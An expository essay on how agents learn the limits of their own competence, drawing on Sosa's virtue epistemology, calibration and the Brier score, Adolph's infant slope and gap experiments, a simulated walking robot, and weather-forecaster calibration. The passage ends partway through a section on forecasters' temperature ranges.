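# How agents learn the limits of their own competence, and what costly errors teach them

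## What it means to know the limits of one's competence

An agent, whether a person or a machine, knows the limits of its competence if it can tell before it acts which tasks it will probably do well and which it will probably fail. Psychologists have looked for this self-knowledge in infants at the top of steep slopes and in adults answering quiz questions. Economists have looked for it in day traders, who buy and sell shares within the day, and computer scientists now look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots. This self-knowledge differs from competence itself, so an average surgeon who sends the hardest patients to a colleague may know her limits better than a brilliant one who operates on everybody.

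An agent's competence boundary is the line between the tasks it does reliably under stated conditions and the tasks it does not. Philosophers have studied what constitutes this boundary, and psychologists have studied how to measure whether someone knows where it is.

### Competence and the choice of what to attempt

The definition needs the words "under stated conditions" because the limits of an agent's competence can change within hours while her skill stays the same. In Marshall's interview *The Virtue Epistemologists* (2016), the philosopher Ernest Sosa says complete competence depends on skill, shape and situation. For an archer, skill is her trained ability to shoot, shape is her present state (tired or alert, drunk or sober), and situation includes conditions such as distance and light. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*,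 finds the same scheme in Sosa's book *Judgment and Agency*, which uses the word "seat" for the innermost part, skill. An archer who is asleep still has her skill but could not hit a target.

Sosa's archers also show why hitting the target is a poor test of whether somebody knows her limits. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) calls a success "apt" if it comes from the agent's competence. If one gust blows a good arrow off course and a second blows it back, the shot was skilful but hit the target by luck, so it was not apt. An archer in a competition is judged only on how she shoots, since she must shoot when her turn comes. A hunter, whom Sosa names Diana, must also choose which shots to take, and she can choose badly. Her shot is "meta-apt" if her competence at choosing shots leads her to take an appropriate risk.

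Either quality can occur without the other. Diana may choose sensibly and miss. She may also shoot after drinking, in a storm, when she turns out to be just sober enough and the wind happens to drop; that shot is apt and she should never have taken it. Sosa reserves his highest grade, "fully apt", for a shot that succeeds through skill because she judged the risk correctly. (He is after a theory of knowledge, in which a belief is a kind of shot at the truth and suspending judgement is a kind of holding fire.)

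Declining to make an attempt can also be a mistake. In the interview with Marshall, Sosa says the agent's full aim is to make the attempt if, and only if, it would be apt. An archer who shoots only at targets a foot away would almost never miss, but Sosa calls that competence unimpressive because it has lost its breadth. The acceptable level of risk also depends on the hunt. Diana can more reasonably take a long shot with a full quiver than with her last arrow. An agent may know its chances perfectly and still take long odds, so Krueger and Heck, in *The End of Overconfidence*, treat the accuracy of confidence and the amount of risk as separate matters.

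Their essay, a review of a book by the psychologist Don Moore, also discusses an old objection to seeking accurate self-estimates. William James imagined himself stranded in the Alps with no way out except a leap across a crevasse, and he thought it best to believe he could make it, since the belief would make success more likely. If James was right, an accurate self-estimate could be a handicap. Moore replies that ability produces both the confidence and the success, so extra confidence alone adds nothing. Krueger and Heck cite an experiment in which Tenney, Logg and Moore led some people to expect a high score on a test. The optimists did no better than the pessimists, although outside observers had predicted that they would. One experiment with a test can't establish whether confidence helps someone leap a crevasse. But James had no choice about jumping, which puts him in the same position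 as the competition archer. Knowing one's limits is mainly useful to an agent that can decline, ask for help or prepare.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

In-advance confidence is the probability of success that an agent states before it attempts a task. If an agent states 70% and then fails, that one failure is little evidence that the estimate was wrong. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) contrasts this with a judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out to be true. That judge is not calibrated, because the stated confidence does not match the actual rate of success. When a calibrated agent gives tasks a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them succeed. If fewer succeed, the agent is overconfident.

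To measure calibration, researchers collect many statements and group them by stated confidence, such as 60% to 69%. They then plot the share that proved true in each group against the group's average confidence. Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration.

An agent can be well calibrated without knowing the limits of its competence. Suppose it faces 100 tasks, 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar, and succeeds at 90% of the familiar ones and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. It then has 45 successes in the first half and 20 in the second, or 65 in all. If it states 65% confidence before every task, its calibration is perfect, because it succeeds at exactly 65% of them. But its answers don't show which half of the tasks to keep from it. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to tasks it will succeed at than to tasks it will fail.

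The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and lower is better. A success after "90%" adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a failure after "90%" adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. Three ways of answering give these results:

| The agent says | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Sum | Brier score (sum ÷ 100) |
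|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% for every task | 45 × 0.1225 + 5 × 0.4225 = 7.625 | 20 × 0.1225 + 30 × 0.4225 = 15.125 | 22.75 | 0.2275 |
| 90% for familiar, 40% for unfamiliar | 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.5 | 20 × 0.36 + 30 × 0.16 = 12 | 16.5 | 0.165 |
| 90% for every task | 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.5 | 20 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 = 24.5 | 29 | 0.29 |

The agent that says 90% and 40% is calibrated and shows where its competence ends. Its score stays above zero because it cannot tell which five familiar tasks will go wrong. The agent that says 90% throughout has extended its confidence on familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones, and it would have done better by saying "50%" every time, which always scores 0.25. The two agents give identical answers on the familiar tasks, so an examiner who tested them only on those would find them equally well calibrated.

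The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the score into parts. In the version for a single stated probability, which Lichtenstein and colleagues set out, the split is

$$B=\bar c(1-\bar c)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(r_t-c_t)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(c_t-\bar c)^2$$

where N is the number of tasks, r_t is one of the levels of confidence the agent uses, n_t is the number of tasks to which it gives that level, c_t is the share of those that succeed, and c̄ is the share of all tasks that succeed. The first term is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 for all three agents. The second is the penalty for bad calibration. The third, which Murphy named resolution, is the credit for sorting the tasks into groups with different success rates. An agent that always says 65% has zero for both and stays at 0.2275. With answers of 90% and 40% the credit is 0.25² = 0.0625, which brings the score down to 0.165. With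 90% throughout there is no credit and a penalty of (0.90 − 0.65)² = 0.0625, and the score goes up to 0.29.

Bad calibration is easier to correct from outside than a failure to distinguish between tasks. If an agent reports 99% confidence on familiar tasks and 80% on unfamiliar ones, but succeeds at 90% and 40% of them, anyone with its record can replace the reported figures with the actual success rates. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Shuford and Brown, who would fit a line to an assessor's past answers and use it to correct new ones. Such a correction doesn't help with an agent that gives every task the same number, because the corrected numbers would all be the same too.

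The difference matters when an agent can refuse tasks. Suppose a success earns one point and a failure loses two. The agent that knows its boundary accepts only the familiar tasks, succeeds at 45 and fails at 5, and finishes with 45 − 10 = 35 points. The agent that estimates a 65% chance of success on every task expects to lose 0.05 points per task (0.65 − 0.70), so it refuses them all and finishes with zero, even though it is perfectly calibrated. The agent that estimates 90% accepts every task, succeeds at 65 and fails at 35, and finishes with 65 − 70 = −5 points.

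### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for at least three different errors, which Moore and Healy separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). One is overestimation, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. About 64% of the empirical studies Moore and Healy found dealt with overestimation, which is the ordinary meaning of the word and the one most directly relevant to knowing the limits of one's competence.

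A student who thinks her score was the best in the class, when half the class beat her, has overrated herself relative to others. Moore and Healy call this overplacement. She can make this mistake even if she knows her own score exactly, because she may be wrong only about everyone else's. Whether the mistake does any harm depends on the task. Krueger and Heck note that a man deciding whether to jump a crevasse needs to know only how far he can jump, whereas an entrepreneur considering a new market must also judge the competitors.

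Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. To measure it, experimenters typically ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. According to Moore and Healy, these ranges contain the answer less than half the time. People can also be overprecise about unflattering beliefs, as when someone is far too certain that she did badly.

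Much of the evidence confounds overestimation with overprecision. In the usual experiment, people answer one question at a time (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and say how likely their answer is to be right. Someone who says 95% too often is both overrating his performance (overestimation) and too sure of what he knows (overprecision), and the two errors can't be separated in the data. Moore and Healy found this design in roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation. They recommend asking people to estimate their score over a whole set of questions.

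On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance yet believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their performance yet believe they did better. Vanity would not produce this pattern, which Moore and Healy attribute to poor information. After a quiz, a person has only a rough sense of how she did, so a sensible estimate lies between that impression and what she expected beforehand. She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to what she expected. Suppose she expected everyone to score 5, but the quiz was so hard that everyone, including her, scored 2. She might estimate her own score at 3 and the others' at 4. She would then overestimate her score by one point and wrongly believe she did worse than the others.

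The same pull towards the middle can blur the boundary of an agent's competence. If the agent with 100 tasks reports 80% confidence on familiar tasks and 50% on unfamiliar ones, its average confidence of 65% matches its average accuracy. But that average hides two errors, because the agent is ten points underconfident on familiar tasks and ten points overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

### What an error tells and what it costs

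Experience is the obvious way for an agent to find the limits of its competence, and people usually credit errors with the teaching. A costly error both informs the agent and takes something from it, such as money, rank, safety or standing, but the loss and the information are separate quantities. Suppose the agent meets a new kind of task and thinks it equally likely that it will succeed at 90% of such tasks or at 40%. A failure is six times as probable in the worse case (0.6 against 0.1), so after one failure the agent should put the chance of the worse case at six in seven, or about 86%. The result is the same whether the agent lost a dollar or broke a leg. The agent also learns from successes, though more slowly. If it had succeeded instead, the chance of the better case would have risen to 69%, and three successes in a row would have raised it to 92%.

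Real learners do not do this sum, and the size of a penalty may change what they take from it. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, point out that feedback tells people about the task and also about how well they are doing, and that the two are easy to confuse. A student with a low mark may have written a bad paper or may have a strict teacher. In their experiments people saw one number, answered with another, and then received points according to the formula

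$$\text{points}=500-a\,(Q-D)^2$$

in which Q was the answer, D the correct value and *a* the severity of the penalty, which the researchers call exactingness. The participants did not know the formula. An answer that was 50 off earned 475 points when *a* was 0.01 and −750 points when *a* was 0.5, for exactly the same mistake. With *a* at zero every answer would earn 500 and nobody could learn anything.

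Across five experiments, people performed best when scoring was moderately severe. Hogarth and colleagues argue that heavy penalties make people drop one strategy after another, so they fail to settle on those that work. Incentives improved performance when scoring was lenient but not when it was severe. When the researchers removed the discouraging effect of severe scoring, performance rose with severity, which suggests that harsh scores carry useful information but that people often react to them badly. These results make it plausible that a heavy loss could also interfere with what someone learns about her own limits, but the experiments measured only how well people did the task.

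When failure has serious consequences, an agent may also avoid the attempts that would show what it can do. A hunter who doesn't shoot never finds out whether the arrow would have hit. This is an example of selective feedback, in which an agent sees results only for the cases it chose to attempt or check. An agent that gives up a whole class of tasks after one painful failure may continue to greatly underestimate its ability because it gets no later results to correct the estimate.

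In Sosa's scheme, an archer may miss because of a fault in her skill, shape or situation, and even a clear miss does not show which. This leaves room for self-attribution bias, the habit of crediting success to one's own ability and blaming failure on chance or circumstance. An archer who blames every miss on the wind can miss for years without lowering her opinion of her skill.

What an agent learns about its limits also depends heavily on the form of the feedback. Outcome feedback is whether a single attempt or judgement was right. Calibration feedback is how often, over many judgements, the agent was right at each level of confidence. The agent that says 90% for every task fails on three unfamiliar tasks in five, but with outcome feedback it has to remember those failures and group them correctly to see the pattern. If it instead got a calibration record that combined all 100 tasks, it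 would learn that it was right only 65% of the time when it said 90%. It might then say 65% for every task, which would be calibrated overall but wouldn't distinguish the tasks it can do reliably from those it can't.

Any agent that is supposed to learn its limits raises three questions. Does it need to make errors, or can it learn from successes, from practice without failure, or from other agents' records? If it needs errors, must they have serious consequences, or would a minor error with a clear result teach it as much? And does the resulting self-knowledge transfer from the tasks where the agent gained it to other tasks?

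Better performance does not by itself show that an agent knows its limits better. Suppose an agent predicts a 90% chance of success on every task but succeeds on only 40% of unfamiliar ones. If practice raised that rate to 90%, the prediction would become accurate without any gain in self-knowledge. A study therefore has to compare the agent's expectations with its results, both before and after the errors. To test for transfer, it also has to include tasks on which the agent's success rate differs from its rate on the old ones, because on similar tasks an agent that has learned where its competence ends will make the same predictions as one that has only grown used to succeeding.

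## Infants at slopes, gaps and drop-offs

Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, has spent some thirty years putting infants at the tops of slopes and the edges of gaps and comparing what they attempt with what they can do. The infants cannot state their chance of success, but like Sosa's hunter, they can decline to try. If they attempt too much, they fall and an experimenter catches them.

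Infants are a hard test case for learning one's own limits because their limits keep changing. Adolph (2008), in *Learning to Move*, points out that body weight nearly quadruples and height doubles in the first two years, and that infants sometimes grow a centimetre or two overnight. Their skill changes just as fast, so an infant who memorised which slopes were too steep would soon be wrong.

### Finding an infant's limit

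In *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (2008), Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues tested infants on slopes using a carpeted walkway with a flat platform at each end and a section about 90 cm long between them. Lowering the far platform tilted the middle section in steps of 2°, up to 50°. Each infant started at the top, while the mother and an assistant stood at the bottom with toys and dry cereal and urged the infant to come down.

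The experimenter starts with an easy slope of 4°. After each success the next slope is 6° steeper, and after two unsuccessful trials in a row it is 4° shallower. An infant that succeeds at 4°, 10° and 16° and then falls twice at 22° will next face 18°. The trials continue, for about 33 on average, until the experimenter finds the steepest slope that the infant manages at least two times in three, with mostly falls or refusals on the slopes just above it. That slope is the infant's competence boundary for one posture on one day. The experimenter then presents slopes well below and well above the boundary and records which ones the infant attempts.

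A 20° slope can be safe for one infant and risky for another, because each infant has its own boundary. An infant that knows its limits goes down safe slopes, and on risky ones it refuses or finds another way down. Adolph counts judgement as perfect when infants avoid an obstacle as often as they would fall if they tried it. This is a form of calibration measured by refusals instead of stated probabilities.

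The procedure detects overconfidence much better than excessive caution, because it counts a refusal the same as a fall when the experimenter searches for the boundary. If an infant could crawl down a 24° slope but refused everything above 16°, the procedure would put its limit at 16° and its judgement would look excellent. Adolph and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure underestimates the ability of infants who never fall. Success near the boundary is also probabilistic, and their laboratory, the NYU Action Lab, is still working on how to estimate the probabilities. Its 2025 publications include *Risky actions* by Franchak, Hospodar and Adolph, on measuring variability in motor performance.

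### From crawling to walking

In a 1997 monograph, Adolph followed infants from their first week of crawling until several weeks after they began to walk, testing them on slopes of up to 36°. Adolph (2000) reports in *Specificity of Learning* that new crawlers plunged headfirst down slopes far beyond their ability. Their judgement improved over weeks of crawling, until they consistently crawled down safe slopes and slid down or avoided risky ones.

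Adolph and colleagues mention experienced crawlers who became so wary of falling that they avoided slopes they had mastered in earlier weeks. These infants may then have stayed too cautious because avoiding a slope gave them no feedback on whether they could manage it.

When the infants began to walk, they tried to walk down slopes they had recently refused to crawl down. Adolph tested some of them on a 36° slope, alternating between crawling and walking trials. They avoided the slope when they were on hands and knees, then stepped over the edge moments later when they were upright. Their errors declined again over weeks of walking, but no faster than they had during crawling.

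The infants learned to judge slopes mostly by crawling and walking on flat floors. None of them had encountered slopes outside the laboratory, and repeated practice on the laboratory slope does not explain their improvement. A control group of the same age and with the same amount of crawling and walking experience judged slopes about as well as the infants Adolph tested repeatedly.

Age doesn't explain how well infants judge slopes either. In the 2008 experiment, 26 crawlers and 25 walkers were tested, all 12 months old. Both groups averaged more than three months of crawling experience, but the walkers had been walking for little more than one month. When their mothers encouraged them, the crawlers attempted only slopes within their abilities, while the walkers repeatedly attempted impossible ones. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that experienced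 crawlers of this age distinguish safe slopes from risky ones to within 2°, while novice walkers go over the edge of a 50° slope on 75% of trials.

To test whether someone else's warning could replace an infant's own experience, Adolph and colleagues also had the mothers discourage their infants, using whatever words, facial expressions and gestures came naturally. The warnings led the walkers to hold back sometimes at 50°, but they still tried to walk down on more than half the trials. Experienced crawlers, who had ignored encouragement to attempt risky slopes, occasionally refused a safe one when their mothers warned them.

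Twenty of 46 crawlers and 6 of 31 walkers dropped out of the analysis, nearly all because they became fussy during a 90-minute session. The results call for some caution because the crawlers who remained were a more selected group. The 1997 within-infant comparisons do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, replaced the slope with a sheer drop-off of adjustable height. They tested 16 experienced crawlers and 17 novice walkers, all 12 months old, and a group of experienced 18-month-old walkers. The crawlers were again accurate, to within 1 cm according to Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda. The novice walkers stepped off a 90-cm drop on half the trials. The 18-month-olds did not try to walk over drops too high for them, so the judgement the novices lacked does come with walking experience.

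### The same infants, sitting and crawling

Adolph's 2000 gap experiment showed the same failure at an earlier change of posture, from sitting to crawling, which makes it less likely that new walkers are simply reckless because walking is exciting. Adolph tested 19 nine-month-olds who had been sitting for 104 days on average and crawling for 45. Each infant faced the gap in both postures within one session. When sitting, they leaned out to reach a toy on a stick, and when crawling, they reached for the far platform, where the toy lay. The gap was 76 cm deep and up to 90 cm wide, with no safety glass.

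Infants could span about 27 cm when sitting but only about 10 cm when crawling, so Adolph compared gaps by how far they exceeded each infant's limit in each posture. At 12 cm over the limit, infants were almost equally likely to fall if they tried to cross, 93% when sitting and 94% when crawling. But they chose very differently in the two postures, falling on 19% of the trials with risky gaps when sitting and on 61% when crawling.

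Six of the 19 infants attempted every gap when crawling, including the 90-cm one, which Adolph describes as "tantamount to crawling into thin air". They showed no discrimination as crawlers, although they judged the gaps finely as sitters. The other 13 showed some discrimination as crawlers but were still badly overconfident. They avoided gaps of 14 to 32 cm more often when crawling than when sitting, but not nearly often enough. Adolph repeated the experiment with 17 more infants and a better apparatus and got the same results. Eight of these 17 fell into the 90-cm gap when crawling but not when sitting.

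At the edge, the infants often stretched out an arm and drew it back, apparently testing how far they could lean. They did this equally often in both postures, so a failure to look does not explain the falls. Trust in the experimenter does not explain them either, because the same experimenter stood by when the infants were sitting, and they were careful then.

### Why the judgement stayed with the posture

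Adolph's explanation starts from balance. A body stays upright only while its sway remains within the region from which its muscles can pull it back. A slope or gap makes that region smaller. To judge whether an action is possible, the infant must estimate how much force it can produce to recover its balance and how much the surface will require.

That estimate depends on posture. A sitting body rotates around the hips, a crawling one around the wrists, and a walking one around the ankles. The muscles that correct the sway also differ, as do eye height and the way the scene flows past the eyes as the body moves. An infant that has learned to use these signals while crawling can apply little of that learning when it stands up. Even postures that look alike can differ in what matters for balance. In *Learning to Move*, Adolph describes infants who were cruising, or walking sideways while holding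 a rail. They judged precisely how far they could reach across a gap in the rail, yet stepped into a 90-cm gap in the floor.

Infants' judgement carried over well to new situations within the same posture, and experienced infants responded sensibly to slopes, gaps and bridges they had never met before. When Adolph and a colleague loaded experienced walkers with lead-weighted shoulder packs, the steepest slope the infants could manage fell by 4° to 5°, and they attempted correspondingly shallower slopes. A child who would walk down 20° with feather-filled packs might attempt only 16° with lead ones.

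Adolph thinks such a child has learned how to find out, on the spot, what its body can do on the surface in front of it. She calls this "learning to learn", a phrase borrowed from the psychologist Harry Harlow. A remembered list of dangerous slopes or a fixed opinion of its own ability could not explain the child's behaviour. The infants' self-knowledge transferred to new obstacles and even to an altered body, provided that they kept their balance in the way they had practised.

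### Is it only fear of heights?

Most of the older research used a "visual cliff", a drop covered with strong glass so that infants can cross it safely. Adolph cites a study by Bertenthal, Campos and Barrett in which 35% of infants with about 11 days of crawling experience avoided the cliff, compared with 65% of those with about 41 days. Researchers usually took this to mean that crawling gives infants a fear of heights. If so, they would be learning about the world (high places are dangerous) and not much about themselves.

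Adolph's main argument against the fear account is that an infant that fears heights should fear them whether it is sitting, crawling or standing. In an interview for The World's *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015), she argues that fear would not produce a separate learning curve each time an infant learns to sit, crawl, cruise or walk. Fear also does not easily explain the behavior of the experienced walkers at the drop-off, who did not retreat from the edge. According to SRCD's *Infants' Avoidance of Drop-Off Reflects Specific Motor Ability, Not Fear* (2012), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, they got down by other means, such as backing or scooting.

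Kretch and Adolph also tested infants of 11 to 14 months on bridges of different widths over drops of different heights. Jarrett (2013), in *Toddlers are afraid of falling but not of heights*, reports that the infants were wary of narrow bridges but that the height of the drop made no difference to them. An adult would accept a narrower plank over a ditch than over a canyon, but these infants responded to how likely they were to fall and ignored how bad the fall would be. They had therefore learned something much closer to a probability of success than to a sense of danger.

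Adolph, Kretch and LoBue (2014), in *Fear of Heights in Infants?*, conclude that researchers have confused avoidance with fear, and LoBue and Adolph (2019), in *Fear in Infancy*, extend the argument to snakes, spiders and strangers. By contrast, *The role of locomotion in psychological development* presents wariness of heights as a real and useful emotion that locomotor experience brings on. According to the National Science Foundation, which helped to fund research by Joseph Campos and David Anderson, their proposed mechanism depends on visual proprioception, the sense of one's own movement that comes from the flow of the scene at the edges of vision. Both sides agree that infants need experience of moving about, and that neither age nor depth perception is enough, but they disagree about what the experience teaches.

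Researchers also disagree about whether what infants learn from crawling transfers to walking. Witherington, Campos and others tested 12-month-olds on a visual cliff and found that new walkers avoided it just as experienced crawlers did. Adolph and colleagues suspected that their own results differed because of the procedure. In their studies, infants first practised crossing the walkway as a game and then heard adults cheering from the far side. The infants at the visual cliff had no warm-up, and the adults were quiet. The 2008 experiment tested this idea by having mothers warn their infants. The novices still went over the edge of the 50° slope more than half the time, so encouragement can't be the whole explanation.

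More recent evidence has not settled whether crawling experience carries over to walking. Another research group followed 25 infants at a real drop-off and at a water-filled one. The infants avoided falling as experienced crawlers and behaved no differently a few weeks after they began to walk, so the researchers concluded that crawling experience does carry over. Adolph's within-infant comparisons are hard to dismiss, but it would be too strong to say that nothing infants learn from crawling helps them once they walk.

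### Falls that cost almost nothing

Infants make many errors they can learn from. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012, *How Do You Learn to Walk?*) observed infants aged 12 to 19 months in free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, or one fall in about 140 steps. Beginners fall more often, and Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report 32 falls an hour for novice walkers aged 12 months, compared with 17 for experienced crawlers of the same age.

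The comparison explains why infants keep walking even though they judge the limits of the skill so badly, because walking benefits them immediately. The novice walkers also took more than twice as many steps as the crawlers and covered three times the distance. Once the researchers allowed for how much the infants moved, the difference in falls disappeared. Being upright let infants see across the room and carry things in their hands.

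Most infant falls are trivial. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) draws on a study by Danyang Han and Adolph of 563 falls by 138 infants aged 13 to 19 months. The infants fussed after 4% of the falls and were back at play within seconds. They walked as much afterwards as before and did not avoid the objects or places involved. Only 2% of the infants had ever had a fall that needed medical attention. Being light, slow and close to the floor helps protect them. If they were the size of adults and moved at adult speed, their falls would involve 18 times as much energy.

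Infants would usually be wrong to learn to avoid the place where they fell. Away from laboratory obstacles, most falls happen because of the infant's own body, as when a leg gives way or one foot catches on the other. Ossmy and colleagues argue that if infants blamed the rug, they would never want to walk. In Sosa's terms, the fault lies in skill or shape, and there may be nothing about the situation worth remembering.

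Infants do not seem to learn to judge slopes and gaps from serious falls. Adolph found that neither earlier falls from heights nor falls during testing predicted which infants would avoid risky obstacles, but uneventful everyday practice in the posture being tested did. Such practice still includes a tumble every few minutes and many wobbles that the infant corrects before falling. The results therefore count against the idea that a painful fall is necessary, but they can't show that practice without any errors would be enough.

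A fall did not teach the infants to avoid even the gap that had caused it. When an infant fell on its first attempt at a given distance, Adolph presented the same gap on the next trial, and the infant tried again 88% of the time. The feedback was immediate and clear, and most infants fussed slightly when they fell, so falling was not entirely painless.

### What a foam pit can teach

Children can learn from falling when the same visible thing causes the fall each time. In *Learning from falling*, Joh and Adolph (2006) tested adults and children of 15, 21, 27, 33 and 39 months on a walkway with a pit of soft foam that looked different from the solid floor. Every age group of children needed several falls to learn to avoid the pit, although more of the older children learned from a single fall, as adults do. Once they learned, they explored the foam more and found other ways across. The children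 showed few signs of distress, so they learned from falls that hardly upset them.

Learning that a particular patch gives way differs from learning to judge slopes. The child has to connect one appearance with one outcome, and knowing that single fact solves the problem. It doesn't help on a steep slope or when the child's body is heavier.

Han and colleagues later used a foam pit to follow infants from 10½ to 15 months, as they changed from crawling to walking. Some infants consistently avoided the pit, while others kept going in, session after session. The researchers compared each infant's behaviour at the pit with its behaviour on solid floor and found that both groups had learned, although by the usual standard the second group had learned nothing. The infants in that group treated the fall as unimportant. Ossmy and colleagues cite the study as evidence that infants can learn from repeated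 falls in one place.

An infant may go over an edge because it expects to succeed, or because it expects to fall and doesn't mind. This is a problem for any study that infers ignorance from repeated falls, including Adolph's 88% figure. A preference for walking could also contribute to the falls. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that new walkers, placed on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, stood up about half the time and walked over the edge. In the gap study, indifference is an unlikely explanation because the infants were cautious when sitting, and falling into the gap was much the same in either posture. Indifference is harder to rule out for the slopes and drop-offs.

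Han and colleagues also found that the avoiders, who minded falling, improved from one session to the next and carried part of their learning from crawling to walking, while the infants who kept falling did neither. The avoiders may also have differed in temperament, attention or skill, any of which could have helped them to learn. Because the researchers did not assign infants to dislike falling, the result does not establish that an error has to be unpleasant before an infant will remember it.

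### A robot with no penalty for falling

Researchers cannot compare how the same infant would develop under different penalties for falling, so Ossmy and colleagues varied the penalty for a simulated two-legged robot, modelled loosely on a real one 57 cm tall. They recorded the paths of 75 infants in free play and combined them into five one-hour training routes. The robot adjusted 24 settings of its gait, such as step size and how high it lifted its feet, to maximise its reward. It gained reward for progress towards each destination and lost reward when it fell.

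The researchers set the penalty for a fall at zero or at 0.5, 1, 2 or 100 times the standard value. They ran every combination of the five penalties, five training routes and five test routes 100 times, for a total of 12,500 simulations.

The robots that had trained with no penalty walked farthest, and those with the heaviest penalty did worst. Zero penalty also produced the best walking on a combined score that subtracted the standard penalty for every fall during the test, so these robots had not simply learned to hurry and crash. The advantage of a lower penalty was generally larger on routes that the robot had not trained on. Ossmy and colleagues suggest that infants benefit in the same way, because cheap falls leave them willing to practise and to try new things. (People in the experiments of Hogarth and colleagues did best under moderately severe scoring, but they were learning a single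 hidden rule.)

Even when the robot received no penalty for falling, a fall reduced its reward by interrupting its walk and making it arrive late. The simulation therefore shows that an additional penalty was harmful when errors already had a natural consequence. It doesn't show that the robot could have learned without any consequences. The penalty also stayed the same throughout each run, whereas infants have many harmless falls and a very few disastrous ones. Ossmy and colleagues recommend studying penalties that change during learning.

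A larger limitation, for self-knowledge, is that the simulation measured how far and how well the robot walked, not whether it learned what it could walk on. The robot never decided whether to go down a slope. Like Sosa's competition archer, it had to head for every target on its route, so the experiment cannot show whether a penalty would have helped it recognise ground it should refuse.

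## Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters state the chance of rain as a percentage, and a rain gauge shows within hours whether it rained. Physicians also judge probabilities all day, but they seldom write them down and may never find out what was wrong with a patient. Forecasters are much better calibrated, and people usually attribute this to the feedback they get. Feedback probably explains part of the difference, but the two professions differ in too many other ways for the comparison alone to show that.

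### A number, a result and a record

In 1965 the US National Weather Service began including a probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide. In *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) report that both forecasters and the public resisted at first. Forecasters had previously used words. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, an account of an early trial in Philadelphia, Stallard notes that some forecasters said "chance" when they meant 50% and others when they meant less than 20%. To avoid criticism, forecasters also often predicted flatly that it would or wouldn't rain when they had no way of knowing.

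A percentage chance of rain can be checked against results if everyone agrees on what it refers to. Officially, it is the chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain at a given point in the forecast area, averaged over the area, and the National Weather Service checks it at a single official gauge. Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 forecasters and found that they often used their own definitions. If a forecaster gives the chance of rain anywhere in the city, her forecast will be checked against a different event from the one she had in mind.

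On a day shift, a forecaster gives the probability of rain for tonight, tomorrow and tomorrow night, each a 12-hour period. A hundred such shifts would produce 300 probabilities, enough to start comparing them with how often it rained. The probabilities also express confidence in a judgement. A forecaster who gives rain a 20% chance is 80% confident that a forecast of "no rain" would be right.

Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in their 1981 review that experienced weather forecasters are quite well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reached the same verdict from the Service's operational forecasts and from experiments. ("Reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated.)

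The Service also measured the accuracy of its forecasts. Cooley, Zbar and colleagues, in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978*, describe gradual improvement in the forecasts of rain and temperature. Polger, in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1978 to March 1982*, describes further gains, although the percentage of correct precipitation forecasts fell after peaking in 1980. The later summary also compares the Brier score of the rain probabilities with the score for simply quoting the local climate record. These gains don't prove that forecasters came to know their limits better. The national centre's guidance forecasts improved over the same years, and better meteorology lowers a Brier score even if forecasters are no better at judging their own limits.

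Murphy and Winkler could check whether the forecasters were well calibrated because they copied a well-calibrated computer. Nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle stated a probability of rain before seeing the computer's figure and another afterwards. On a scoring rule equivalent to the Brier score, the computer did slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and slightly worse in Seattle. Seeing its figure improved the forecasters' average score very slightly in Great Falls and worsened it very slightly in Seattle. So the forecasters could produce probabilities of about the same quality without seeing the computer's, although they may have learned something from months of seeing such figures.

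### Forecasters on unfamiliar questions

Most calibration experiments had used simple laboratory tasks and people with no special expertise. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, doubted that the results would hold for experts at work, so they ran their experiments in forecast offices. In two of the experiments, forecasters gave kinds of probability that their job did not normally require, which makes those experiments a test of transfer.

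The Service's temperature forecasts did not include probabilities. Between August 1972 and March 1973, four experienced forecasters in Denver predicted high and low temperatures and said how uncertain they were. Each began with a median, a temperature they thought the actual one was equally likely to be above or below.

Two of the forecasters then built ranges around the median by a series of even bets. A forecaster whose median was 60°F would find the temperature that divided everything below 60°F into two equally likely parts, then do the same above it. The range between these two points had a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature. Splitting the outer part on each side again gave a 75% range. The other two forecasters were given ranges 5°F and 9°F wide, centred on their own medians, and had to say how likely each was to contain the temperature.

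| Range | Stated probability | Share of ranges that held the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster chose the width | 50% | 45% |
| Forecaster chose the width | 75% | 73% |
| Fixed at 5°F | 60% on average | 46% |
| Fixed at 9°F | 80% on average | 66% |

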